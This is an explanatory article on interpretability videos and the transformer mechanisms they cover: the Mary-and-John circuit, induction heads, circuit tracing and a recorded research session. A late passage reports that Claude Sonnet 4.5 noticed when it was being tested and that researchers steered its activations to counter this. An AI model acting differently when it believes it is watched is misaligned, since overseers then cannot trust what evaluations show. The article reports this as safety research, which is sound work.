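# Video walkthroughs and visual explainers of how transformers work inside

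## Transformers, interpretability and three kinds of video

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models, including those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given a piece of text, it predicts what comes next. Engineers write the program that carries out the arithmetic, but training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers the program multiplies by. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Someone can therefore know every operation a model performs and still have little idea why it gave a particular answer.

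Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works on this problem. Since 2021 some of its researchers have filmed themselves discussing papers and running experiments, and in 2024 the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown began animating the inner workings of transformers for people with no background in the subject. All of these videos rely on a small set of terms, which are easiest to learn by following one sentence through a model.

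### One sentence through a transformer

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains a good part of how it does this. Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, presumably because "the", "a" or "his" could also come next.

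The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wang and colleagues chose names that are each a single token. The program often splits longer words into several tokens. In *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, the text version of a 3Blue1Brown video, Sanderson and Sun (2024) split "cleverest" into "cle", "ve" and "rest", then pretend for simplicity that every token is a whole word.

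The next step is embedding, which uses a table with one vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in the model's vocabulary. GPT-3's table has 50,257 vectors of 12,288 numbers each. A token's vector in the table is the same in any context, so both Johns in the sentence start with the same one. GPT-2 small then adds a second vector for the token's position, and at this stage position is the only difference between the two Johns.

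From here on, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every later part of the model takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

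Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads that run in parallel. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it selects which tokens to copy from by matching the current token's query with the earlier tokens' keys. In the Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues found heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already occurred. Other heads carry this information to the last word, "to", where it causes a final group, the "name mover" heads, to attend less to John and copy the other name, Mary.

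After each attention layer comes an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) puts about two-thirds of GPT-3's parameters in these blocks, but researchers have found them harder to interpret than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they studied and called this a major weakness. Wang and colleagues also concentrated on attention heads. In a preliminary check, they found that GPT-2 small still did well on the task when they removed any single MLP block except the first, but failed when they removed all the blocks after the first. So the MLP blocks matter for the Mary sentence, but the account of the heads doesn't explain what the blocks contribute.

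GPT-2 small repeats the pair of steps 12 times. It then predicts the next token using only the last token's vector, which began as "to", so the information needed to predict "Mary" has to be in that vector by now. A final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write more than one token, the program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

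### What interpretability researchers look for

The steps above are part of the transformer's design, and anyone can read them in the code. Researchers had to discover the heads that detect a repeated name, because no engineer put them there. Elhage and colleagues compare the search for such mechanisms to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

Mechanistic interpretability assumes that the inside of a model has structure, and that the algorithms that fit most naturally into a transformer are ones that make sense to people. The Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda calls this a "bold hypothesis" in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View. He also warns that researchers in this field fool themselves very easily. He is most confident about the case of a one-layer transformer that learned to add the way a clock does, wrapping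 round to zero. It represents numbers as rotations round a circle and combines the rotations. The model is very small and its task is very tidy, and Nanda says that real models are messier.

Researchers describe what they find in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a text being Python code or a token being the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, says the idea is fuzzy and best grasped from examples. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's vector space, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Sanderson and Sun give the standard example, in which the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". They report that in the model they tried, "queen" was a little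 further off than the example suggests.

A neuron is one entry of the vector between the two matrices of an MLP block. Nanda's glossary describes neurons that respond to unrelated features, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In their lesson on stored facts, Sanderson and Sun tell viewers that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature. That claim now needs some qualification, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were just as sparse a basis as the output of sparse autoencoders, a tool researchers developed to pull features apart. A description in terms of neurons therefore need not involve more active pieces than one in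 terms of extracted features.

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit for the Mary sentence uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues sort those 26 into seven classes. Some of them make the correct name less likely, which the researchers speculate may hedge against confident mistakes. The circuit also fails the hardest test the researchers set for it.

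Researchers use ablation, switching off a part of a model to see what changes, to check that the part does what they think it does. When Wang and colleagues set a head's output to zero, the results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the head's usual level of output. So they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who and keeps the rest. They were surprised to find that when they switched off the name movers, other heads that normally do not copy the name began to do so. A researcher who looked only at the final answer could therefore switch off an important part, see little change and wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

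### The three kinds of video

In a paper walkthrough, a researcher reads through a paper, often their own, and comments on it. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda talks for three hours about a paper he co-wrote while at Anthropic. He promises his opinions on which parts people underrate, which are "a bit of a waste of time" and which will replicate, and warns that his co-authors may disagree. Papers seldom include such opinions. These videos get little editing. *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda's conversation with three of the people who wrote the Mary paper, was trimmed by an amateur on a first attempt, and a technical fault lost the picture of Nanda. Walkthroughs are mainly for someone who has the paper open and is stuck on it. When The Inside View's interviewer admitted to listening to one while lifting weights, Nanda protested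 that he had made it a video rather than a podcast only because of the diagrams.

A research recording shows a researcher working on a question in real time, with the errors left in. It is meant to show how long the work takes, how often it goes wrong, and what confusion looks like up close. Nanda (2022), in *Real-Time Research Recording*, set out to film "warts and all" research, including 15 minutes spent debugging a training run. His intended viewers are people who want to do such research themselves, and when The Inside View's interviewer asked how he goes about it, his first answer was to watch the recordings. He had seven hours of them online by then and another 16 unreleased. The recordings are not a random sample of research, since Nanda chose a small, self-contained question because it would record well, and says he would not have published the result if it had been too much of a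 mess.

An animated explainer is a scripted and edited video that teaches a mechanism with moving diagrams, typically made by a professional explainer. Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, trained in mathematics and does not work in interpretability. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* series began in 2017 and reached transformers in April 2024. It assumes very little knowledge. The first transformer chapter explains what machine learning is before it gets to vectors, using the example of predicting a house's price from its floor area. Sanderson and Sun say their aim in the chapter on MLP blocks is to step through the computations and make them memorable.

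Memorable examples are usually simple, and simple examples are rarely found in trained models. In *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) explain attention with a head that passes the meaning of adjectives to the nouns they describe, so that "fluffy" and "blue" change the vector for "creature". They tell viewers that they made this example up and that what real heads do is much harder to make out. For the Mary sentence, by contrast, researchers measured a trained model before drawing the diagram.

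### How researchers began to film themselves

Nanda credits his walkthroughs to Nick Cammarata, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had made a video called "Let's Play: Building Blocks of Interpretability". The name comes from video games, where a "let's play" is a recording of someone playing and talking as they go.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) suited a video walkthrough because it appeared in the online journal Distill with interactive graphics that readers could play with. It examines GoogLeNet, an image classifier rather than a transformer. A reader can move the pointer over parts of the network and see, for example, how a detector for floppy ears contributes to the label "labrador retriever". Cammarata, who did not co-write it, read through the paper on camera, tried the graphics and commented. Nanda was struck that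 people seemed to like the result and that it had taken almost no effort compared with writing a paper.

One evening Nanda tried the same with the Anthropic paper, which he thought was very good but most people did not understand. He says in the interview that he sat in a call booth at a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area until three in the morning, talking into his laptop's microphone and drawing diagrams on the trackpad, with almost no preparation. The video got about 5,000 views, as far as he could remember. He later switched to going through papers with a guest, mainly because he was less likely to put off an appointment than a solo recording.

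Anthropic's own researchers had started earlier, with informal talks for colleagues at other institutions. They posted these on Transformer Circuits as *Transformer Circuit Videos* and asked viewers to treat them like early results at a group meeting, with errors "very possible". The first few came before the paper that superseded them. Researchers still make videos of this sort. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, released a two-part YouTube series, "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", to accompany a collection of results on tracing circuits.

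Several people told Nanda that they had read the Anthropic paper without understanding it, and that it made sense once they had listened to him. This is weak evidence that the format works, because Nanda is passing on compliments about his own video. But if those people are even partly right, he conveyed something in those three hours that the paper's 25 authors had not managed to put on the page. What does video show of research that papers leave out? Animated explainers raise the opposite worry, because their scripts leave out the mess on purpose. Someone who has watched "fluffy" and "blue" flow into "creature" may remember the picture long after forgetting that Sanderson made it up. Do polished explanations leave viewers with a false idea of what happens inside a transformer?

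## Researchers talking through their papers

Anthropic released a playlist of informal talks in December 2021, alongside its paper on the mathematics of transformers. It warned viewers about errors and, on Transformer Circuits, asked them to take the talks with "a big grain of salt". It also said it expected the talks to interest mainly people already trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. One such person watched the whole playlist and summarized it in a post also called *Transformer Circuits*. The post highlights two findings, a kind of attention head called an induction head and an "induction bump" that appears early in training. One of the researchers replied that the new paper covered more or less the first half of the videos, and that a second paper, mainly about the bump, was coming.

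That paper came out on 8 March 2022, about eleven weeks after the videos. Chris Olah, the senior researcher on the project, also covered the same material in a Stanford lecture, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, when he was still "a month or two" from publishing. He told the students that it was his first public talk on the work and that he was still confused about some of it. The lecture has a transcript, so readers can compare what he thought then with what the team later published.

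### How an induction head works

Olah started with the simplest case, a transformer with one layer of attention and no MLP blocks. He described it as a giant table in which the current token and a token somewhere earlier in the text together make certain next tokens more likely.

The table has odd bugs. Suppose "Lloyd" appeared earlier and the current token is a capital "L". A head attends to "Lloyd" and raises the probability of "loyd". If the current token is "C" instead, the same head may attend to "Lloyd" and raise the probability of "atherine", since one name makes another more likely. But a head's output depends only on the token it attends to, so it has to raise both endings in both cases, which makes "Cloyd" and "Latherine" more likely too.

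A second layer allows much better predictions, which Nanda explained to The Inside View using his own name. Suppose each name is a single token, the text has already mentioned "Neel Nanda" once, and the model has just read "Neel" again. "Nanda" is an unlikely word in general, but a very good guess here.

To make that guess, the model has to find the token that came after the first "Neel". This is hard because a head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key separately, and the key for "Nanda" initially has no information about the token before it. So a head in an earlier layer first copies information from each token to the next, and the vector at "Nanda" then includes the information that the previous token was "Neel". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Neel" looks for a token that followed a "Neel", finds "Nanda", and raises the probability that "Nanda"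 comes next. A standard one-layer model can't do this because it takes two heads in different layers.

Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) test for induction heads with random tokens in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They give the model a random sequence twice and count a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more likely. The model can't have memorised a random sequence in training, so a head that passes must be using the context.

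### The bump

Models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olah and his colleagues used this difference to measure in-context learning, the ability to learn from the text without any change to the parameters. They took the loss (the penalty for giving the right token a low probability) at the 50th token and subtracted the loss at the 500th.

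Olsson and colleagues found that this number jumps during training rather than rising gradually. In the models they studied, it is below 0.15 nats until the model has read about 2.5 billion tokens, then reaches about 0.4 by 5 billion and stays there. A nat is a unit of information, and a gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads form over the same period. The change is large enough to show as a small bump in the overall training curve, which otherwise only flattens out. One-layer models have no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

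Olah presented this to the Stanford students as a mystery, starting with the unexplained jump and then looking for its cause. He said that in small models, induction heads seemed to explain all of in-context learning. For large models he had only correlational evidence, though he found it "pretty suggestive", and he acknowledged that other mechanisms might form in the same short window.

The paper reaches the same conclusion as the lecture but supports it with more evidence. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, ran more than 50,000 ablations and graded the strength of their evidence. For small models without MLP blocks, they call the evidence strong and causal. For small models with MLP blocks, they are confident that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but less confident that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence that they account for most of it is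 only correlational, because the team had no ablations of its full-scale models. The paper's most compelling alternative explanation, which Olah had mentioned in passing, is that large models have room for other pairs of cooperating heads, which might form at the same time and account for much of the in-context learning.

They also altered the transformer so that each token's key could blend in the key of the token before it, which gives a single layer what it needs to build an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. This is better evidence than two curves rising together, but it only shows what is enough to produce the jump. A large model could still be doing something else as well.

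The lecture and the paper differ most in their demonstrations. Olah showed an attention head processing a French sentence followed by its English version. At the English "I", the head attended to the French word for "am", which was the right word to use in predicting the next one. He then showed a head picking up a rule he had invented, which assigned "true" or "false" to pairs such as "April dog". He said that other things could be going on, but that the examples made it much more plausible to him that induction heads account for the impressive things large models do in context.

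In the paper, Olsson and colleagues measure similar examples. The pattern-matching head sends about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier lines. The translation head scores only 0.20 on their measure of copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies text literally, and they guess that later layers have to finish the translation. They rate this whole line of argument as showing only plausibility. Watching a head attend to the right French word is probably more persuasive than it should be.

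After the bump, large models seemed to do no more in-context learning than small ones, and the viewer who wrote up the playlist seriously doubted that this was the whole story. Olsson and colleagues list the same puzzle among their "unexplained curiosities". Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that all the models improve by about the same amount. The same improvement is presumably harder to get from a better starting point. Olsson and colleagues say this makes the result strange rather than shocking, which seems fair but doesn't explain much.

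Later evidence supports the basic finding. Nanda told The Inside View that he had since found induction heads in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters; the largest model in the paper had 13 billion. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, call the evidence for these heads robust but say that relatively little is known about how they emerge and how much they vary.

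The informal style caught on quickly. Within days of the first paper, a reader posted a video, *Mechanistic interpretability for the MLP layers*, with early thoughts on the part the paper left out. One of the paper's authors called the video "impressive (and touching)". Anthropic has since taken a similarly informal approach in writing, asking readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

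### Nanda's walkthroughs

Nanda recorded his walkthrough of the framework paper in one take in October 2022, after he had left Anthropic. On his page for the walkthrough, he calls the paper the coolest he has had the privilege of working on, but also long, dense and at times confusing.

Viewers seem to have valued his frankness. One, who had to study the paper for a reading group and had earlier tried to read it with little success, found it most useful to learn which parts of the mathematics mattered and which, like tensor products, could be left alone. The paper uses tensor products as a notation for attention heads. The main point of the notation, which Olah had put in words in his lecture, is that which tokens a head looks at and what it copies from them are separate matters. Someone who understands that can follow much of the argument without the notation.

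Another viewer loved the video but still didn't quite understand the material, and expected to rewatch at least parts of it. This viewer wanted better diagrams than Nanda could draw on a trackpad, and had the most trouble with induction heads, where more examples would have helped. That is a weakness, since induction heads are the paper's best-known result. It may result from working without preparation, since someone who knows as well as Nanda does how the two heads fit together can easily explain them too fast.

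These few comments come from people who cared enough to write, and nobody tested what they had learned. The reading-group viewer's comment is still more informative than general praise because it describes a specific benefit.

Nanda later recorded *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* with a guest, Charles Frye of the teaching project Full-Stack Deep Learning. Nanda says he hopes that people who haven't read the paper can follow. He and Frye got only partway through it in the first video. Nanda encourages other researchers to try the format because he finds the usefulness for the effort "way better than writing papers". That may well be true for him, but a walkthrough still needs someone to have written the paper.

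### The circuit for Mary and John

Nanda discussed *Interpretability in the Wild* on video with Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the paper at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. On the video's page, he recommends the first part, about an hour on the main themes, to everyone, and the second, a technical reading, to anyone who wants more. He thought the paper showed how to reverse-engineer real models rigorously and gave "maybe the third example" of a well understood circuit in one.

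The sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues describe three steps for completing it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They argue that the 26 heads carry out these steps.

The circuit's first step happens at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads do the same job less directly. An earlier head marks "went", the word after the first "John", as having followed a "John", and the induction heads find it. An induction head would normally make "went" more likely, but here the circuit uses its output to record the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues expected to find known parts, but not in this role, and they did not work out how the heads do it.

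Next, at the final word "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S for the subject, John) collect this information from the second "John" and add it to the queries of the name movers, the heads that will write the answer. The information includes both the name to avoid and its position, but position matters more. When the researchers fed the S-inhibition heads signals from sentences with the names in different positions, performance dropped almost as much as when they disrupted the heads directly. Changing the name while keeping the position had little effect. So the model solves the problem largely with a pointer, which records where the name is rather than what it is.

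Finally, three name mover heads give Mary 59% of their attention on average, and John little. They copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the right name was among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers found all this by working backwards from the answer. They used a method called path patching, in which they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sends along one route with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the answer got much worse, that route was carrying information that mattered to the answer. After finding the name movers, they looked for the heads that influence them, and so on back to the start.

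Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by ablating every head outside the circuit, and the model kept 87% of its usual gap in score between "Mary" and "John". A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads does about as well, so they added a harder test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for heads they picked at random and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found combinations for which the two differed by as much as 87% of the original gap, which means the circuit lacks some of the mechanisms the full model uses to produce "Mary".

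The explanation did yield a prediction. If the model relies on which name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence, such as one about Mary having a good day, before John hands over the milk. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The extra length didn't cause the errors, because the error rate fell to 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead of "Mary". Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand why the sentences confuse the model, and Variengien listed this among the open problems that accompany the video.

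### Do backup heads come from dropout?

Another question on the same list is why some heads take over when others fail. With all three name movers switched off, the gap in score fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. Before that, four of the eight resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two tended to copy John.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. A model trained this way has to cope with missing parts, so it would make sense for it to develop backups. The smallest version of GPT-Neo, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, is about the size of GPT-2 small. One viewer recalled in the discussion of the video that EleutherAI trained it without dropout. If dropout causes backup heads, GPT-Neo shouldn't have any, but Conmy had mentioned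 during the walkthrough that it did seem to have some.

The viewer wondered whether GPT-Neo was just a strange model, and supported this with the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings, which was 0.225 in GPT-2 small and 0.960 in GPT-Neo. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular, so GPT-Neo seemed to give nearly every word in its vocabulary the same vector.

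Another participant found this hard to believe, guessed that all the vectors shared a large constant part, and checked. The average similarity was about 0.93, and fell to 0.0024 once the mean vector was subtracted. That drop is weak evidence for the guess, since subtracting the mean brings the average similarity of almost any set of vectors close to zero. The lengths confirm it. A typical embedding had length 11.4 and the mean vector had length 11, so nearly all of each vector was the shared part. The average similarity expected from those lengths is (11/11.4)², or about 0.93, which matches the measured value. With the shared part removed, the words differed from one another in the usual way. Nobody in the discussion knew what the shared part was for.

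Conmy then reported his own experiments on GPT-Neo. He gave the model random tokens followed by a repeat of them, and found four heads in one layer that behaved like induction heads. Switching off one of them, head 6.1, made the predictions worse, while switching off the other three made them better. But when 6.1 was already off, switching off the other three as well made the predictions even worse.

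His impression was that models trained without dropout still compensate, but less. This suggests that dropout isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because these were induction heads, not name movers, and GPT-Neo and GPT-2 differ in more than dropout. According to Nanda's page, GPT-Neo even solves the Mary sentence differently, relying on its MLP blocks. Still, people discussing the video used data to partially answer a question that the paper had left to future work.

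### A walkthrough from 2025

By 2025 researchers were tracing circuits in models that people actually used. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* (2025) is a nearly two-hour video interview with Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of one of two Anthropic papers on circuit tracing. He shares his screen and takes the hosts through the results. Like Nanda, he uses his own name as an example to explain induction heads.

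The newer method works with features instead of whole heads. Researchers train a second, more readable set of components to stand in for parts of the model, then draw a graph of which features activate which others on a given prompt. Ameisen's first example is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" in a single pass, and the graph has a feature for Texas between the prompt and the answer. To check that the model relied on this step, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

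His other main example is a rhyme. When Claude 3.5 Haiku has finished the first line of a couplet, features for possible rhyme words are active before it writes any of the second line. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model would normally end the next one with "night". The researchers suppressed that feature and added one for "green", and the model instead wrote a line about verdant meadows that led up to "green". Ameisen says he hadn't assumed that models plan ahead like this, and that the result changed his mind a good deal.

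Remarks like these are much of what the interview adds to the papers, as is the story of Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic had earlier released this version of the model with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge permanently turned up, so that it brought the bridge into everything. When one of the hosts asked why they had picked that feature, Ameisen said that somebody came across it, everyone who tried the internal demo found it hilarious, and there had never been a list of candidates.

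Ameisen is also more cautious than his hosts. One Latent Space host said the Dallas result pretty much disproves the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", machines that only stitch together phrases from their training data. Ameisen doesn't like the phrase either, but he says some people read the same paper and concluded that the model just mashes together a lot of rules of thumb, and that the interpretation depends on the reader. He also points out that the stand-in components capture only part of what happens inside the model.

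### How the 2022 videos have aged

Researchers still use the Mary circuit's task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, looks for signs in GPT-2 small that it is about to get a sentence wrong. The model gets about 80% of the answers right there, compared with 99.3% in the original paper. The lower figure may come from a different scoring method, since Wang and colleagues checked only which of the two names the model preferred.

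The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 doing this for the name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. This makes the circuit a poor test of whether an AI agent can do interpretability research, because the agent might remember the answer instead of finding it.

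The hopes around the circuit have held up less well. One viewer told Nanda in a comment under the 2022 video that understanding networks in such detail would not scale to complicated questions, such as whether a model is deceiving its users. The viewer thought people would want methods that reveal a model's general properties without anyone having to understand the details. The reply was that the results so far fitted both views, but were still evidence that detailed understanding could work really well.

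Nanda has since come much closer to the viewer's position. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for Rob Wiblin's podcast, 80,000 Hours, Nanda no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer models completely and said he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to detect one property. Nanda called the technique really boring but said it works.

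In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind has changed its aims. His first example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but it had also become very good at noticing when it was being tested. The researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and the researchers could go back to looking for misbehaviour. Nanda notes, with an expletive, that this work made no use of near-complete understanding of the model, the goal that had excited the field for years.

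His second example is his own team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to score better on measures of how well the autoencoders broke a model into readable pieces. He learned more once the team asked what autoencoders were useful for. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, autoencoders did worse than probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal vectors to shift its behaviour).

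As far as anyone knows, the heads in GPT-2 small do what Nanda and his guests said they do. But Nanda has since changed his view of whether explaining a behaviour head by head is the best use of a researcher's time. The 2022 video enthusiastically presents his old view, which a new viewer could easily take for current advice. Its page still invites people to apply to a Redwood programme with a deadline of 13 November and lists open problems about individual heads for newcomers to try.

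Nanda's team still follows its curiosity about whatever looks odd, which is why it had recently been reading through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3. But it aims to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that would show whether it has found anything true and useful. If it can't find one, it tries another approach or problem.

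## A recorded research session: can a transformer work out word order?

On 1 November 2022 Nanda posted a video of himself doing research rather than explaining a finished paper. He was trying to find out whether a small transformer with no information about position could learn to predict the previous token. A model with two layers learned to do it, but the video ended before he had fully worked out how. The session was also a test of EasyTransformer, a software library he was writing for looking inside transformers.

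The task isn't trivial, even though the previous token is in the input, because attention by itself ignores order. A head takes a weighted average over tokens, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its items. GPT-2 handles this with position vectors. Without them, the first layer would receive the same three vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Predicting the previous token isolates this problem, because the model only has to find the token one place back and copy it. Language models also use this operation when processing ordinary text. An induction head, for example, works only if an earlier head has copied information from each token to the next.

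### Why two layers are enough

In transformers that write text, a head can attend to the current token and earlier ones, but a rule called the causal mask blocks it from attending to later ones.

Irie (2025) illustrates the consequence in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* with two sequences, (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). Suppose the model at c has to name the previous token, which is b in the first sequence and a in the second. With one layer, a head at c averages over the same three tokens with the same weights in both cases, so its output is identical and the model must get one of them wrong.

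With two layers, the first position's vector contains information only about a in the first sequence and only about b in the second. A second-layer head at c can attend to that vector, so the head's output can differ between the two sequences.

That proves the information is available, but a model still needs a way to use it. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) construct one by hand in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. In their construction, every text begins with the same special marker. A head in the first layer has identical keys for all tokens, so it attends evenly to every token up to the current one. It copies the number 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else, then averages them. At position 4, for example, it averages 1, 0, 0 and 0 to get 0.25. At position n the result is 1/n, which the MLP block that follows can convert into the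 position itself.

A head in the second layer can then attend to the previous token. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that later layers can make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. To pick out the previous token when the current position is n, the head can give each position m a score of 2(n − 1)m − m². This score is an ordinary dot product of a query containing 2(n − 1) and −1 with a key containing m and m². At position 4, the scores for positions 1 to 4 are 5, 8, 9 and 8. Position 3 scores highest, and if the model multiplies all the scores by a large number, the head attends to almost nothing else.

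One layer can't do this, even though its head can compute 1/n, because the head adds each token's position to its vector only after the first layer has compared its queries and keys.

One viewer guessed that none of this would work without the causal mask. Nanda agreed, calling that case "purely symmetric". If all four tokens in a text can attend to one another, the evenly attending head gets 0.25 at every position. That value depends on the length of the text but not on a token's position.

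Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, using models that fill in missing words and can attend to the text on both sides. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The models' perplexity was about 4 with position information and 147 without it.

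### What the recorded model had learned

The 1/n construction shows that a solution exists. The model in the video may have found a different one.

A viewer with the username MadHatter gave the best description of where the video stopped. MadHatter saw "fairly clean positional embeddings coming out of MLP0", the MLP block in the first layer, and tokens attending to themselves in the second layer. The positional embeddings fit the construction well, since that block would convert 1/n into a position. The second-layer attention is odd, because a head that attends only to the current token can't fetch the previous one. MadHatter suggested that the head might be erasing the current token's own information, which would otherwise interfere with the answer. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

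Other mechanisms could produce positional information in the first layer, and at least two of them need no marker. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes one, which relies on averages varying less than the values being averaged. If a head attends evenly to four unrelated vectors, the numbers in its output have about a quarter of the variance they would have with one. The amount of variance therefore indicates how many tokens came before. Chi and colleagues found this effect in an untrained transformer with random parameters, and it was still there in a fully trained model.

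*Positional Information Can Emerge Through Causal Attention Making Nearby Token Embeddings Similar* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2024) proposes that a model could work out word order from the similarity between neighbours. The first 10 tokens make up most of an average over the first 11, but only a tenth of an average over the first 100. If the tokens' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions m and n, where m is the smaller, is the square root of m/n. That gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.32 for positions 10 and 100. Zuo and colleagues also found that neighbours were more similar in both trained and randomly initialised models.

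The causal mask produces some positional information before training starts, so the model may only have to learn to read it.

To find out which of these the recorded model used, someone would have to intervene on it. If it relied on a marker, for instance, changing what the first-layer head copies from the first token should disrupt the position information for all later tokens. The *Tutorials* documentation for TransformerLens, as Nanda's library is now called, accurately says that the video's notebook trains the model and "makes a start at analysing" it.

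### Fifteen minutes of loss spikes

Nanda had to get the model to train properly before he could analyse it. Its loss kept spiking, and he spent about 15 minutes of the video on this problem.

At each training step, the program measures the loss on some examples and adjusts the parameters a little to reduce it. The learning rate sets how large the adjustments are. Big adjustments at the beginning can make training unstable, so researchers often start with a low rate and raise it to the intended level over the first hundred steps or so, a practice called warm-up.

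MadHatter worked out what had probably gone wrong. To warm up over 100 steps, the program should multiply the learning rate by step/100 until that fraction reaches 1, and by 1 from then on. The multiplier should therefore be the smaller of step/100 and 1, which programmers write as "min". Nanda's code had "max", which takes the larger.

| Training step | Multiplier with "max" | Multiplier with "min" |
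|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1 |

With "max" there is no warm-up, and the learning rate keeps rising after step 100. A run of 3,000 steps would end with a rate 30 times too high. Adjustments that large can easily overshoot better parameters and leave the model worse than before.

Bugs like this are hard to find because the program runs without an error message, and for the first hundred steps the learning rate is never above the intended level. As MadHatter pointed out, this explains why training went well at first and only went wrong later. The spikes are also a misleading place to start looking for the cause, because nothing in the code changes when they appear.

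MadHatter noticed that Nanda had linked to the code. Changing "max" to "min" and running the notebook again gave a much smoother curve. The published notebook evidently still had the bug, so Nanda had not found it in his 15 minutes, though the model had learned the task despite it.

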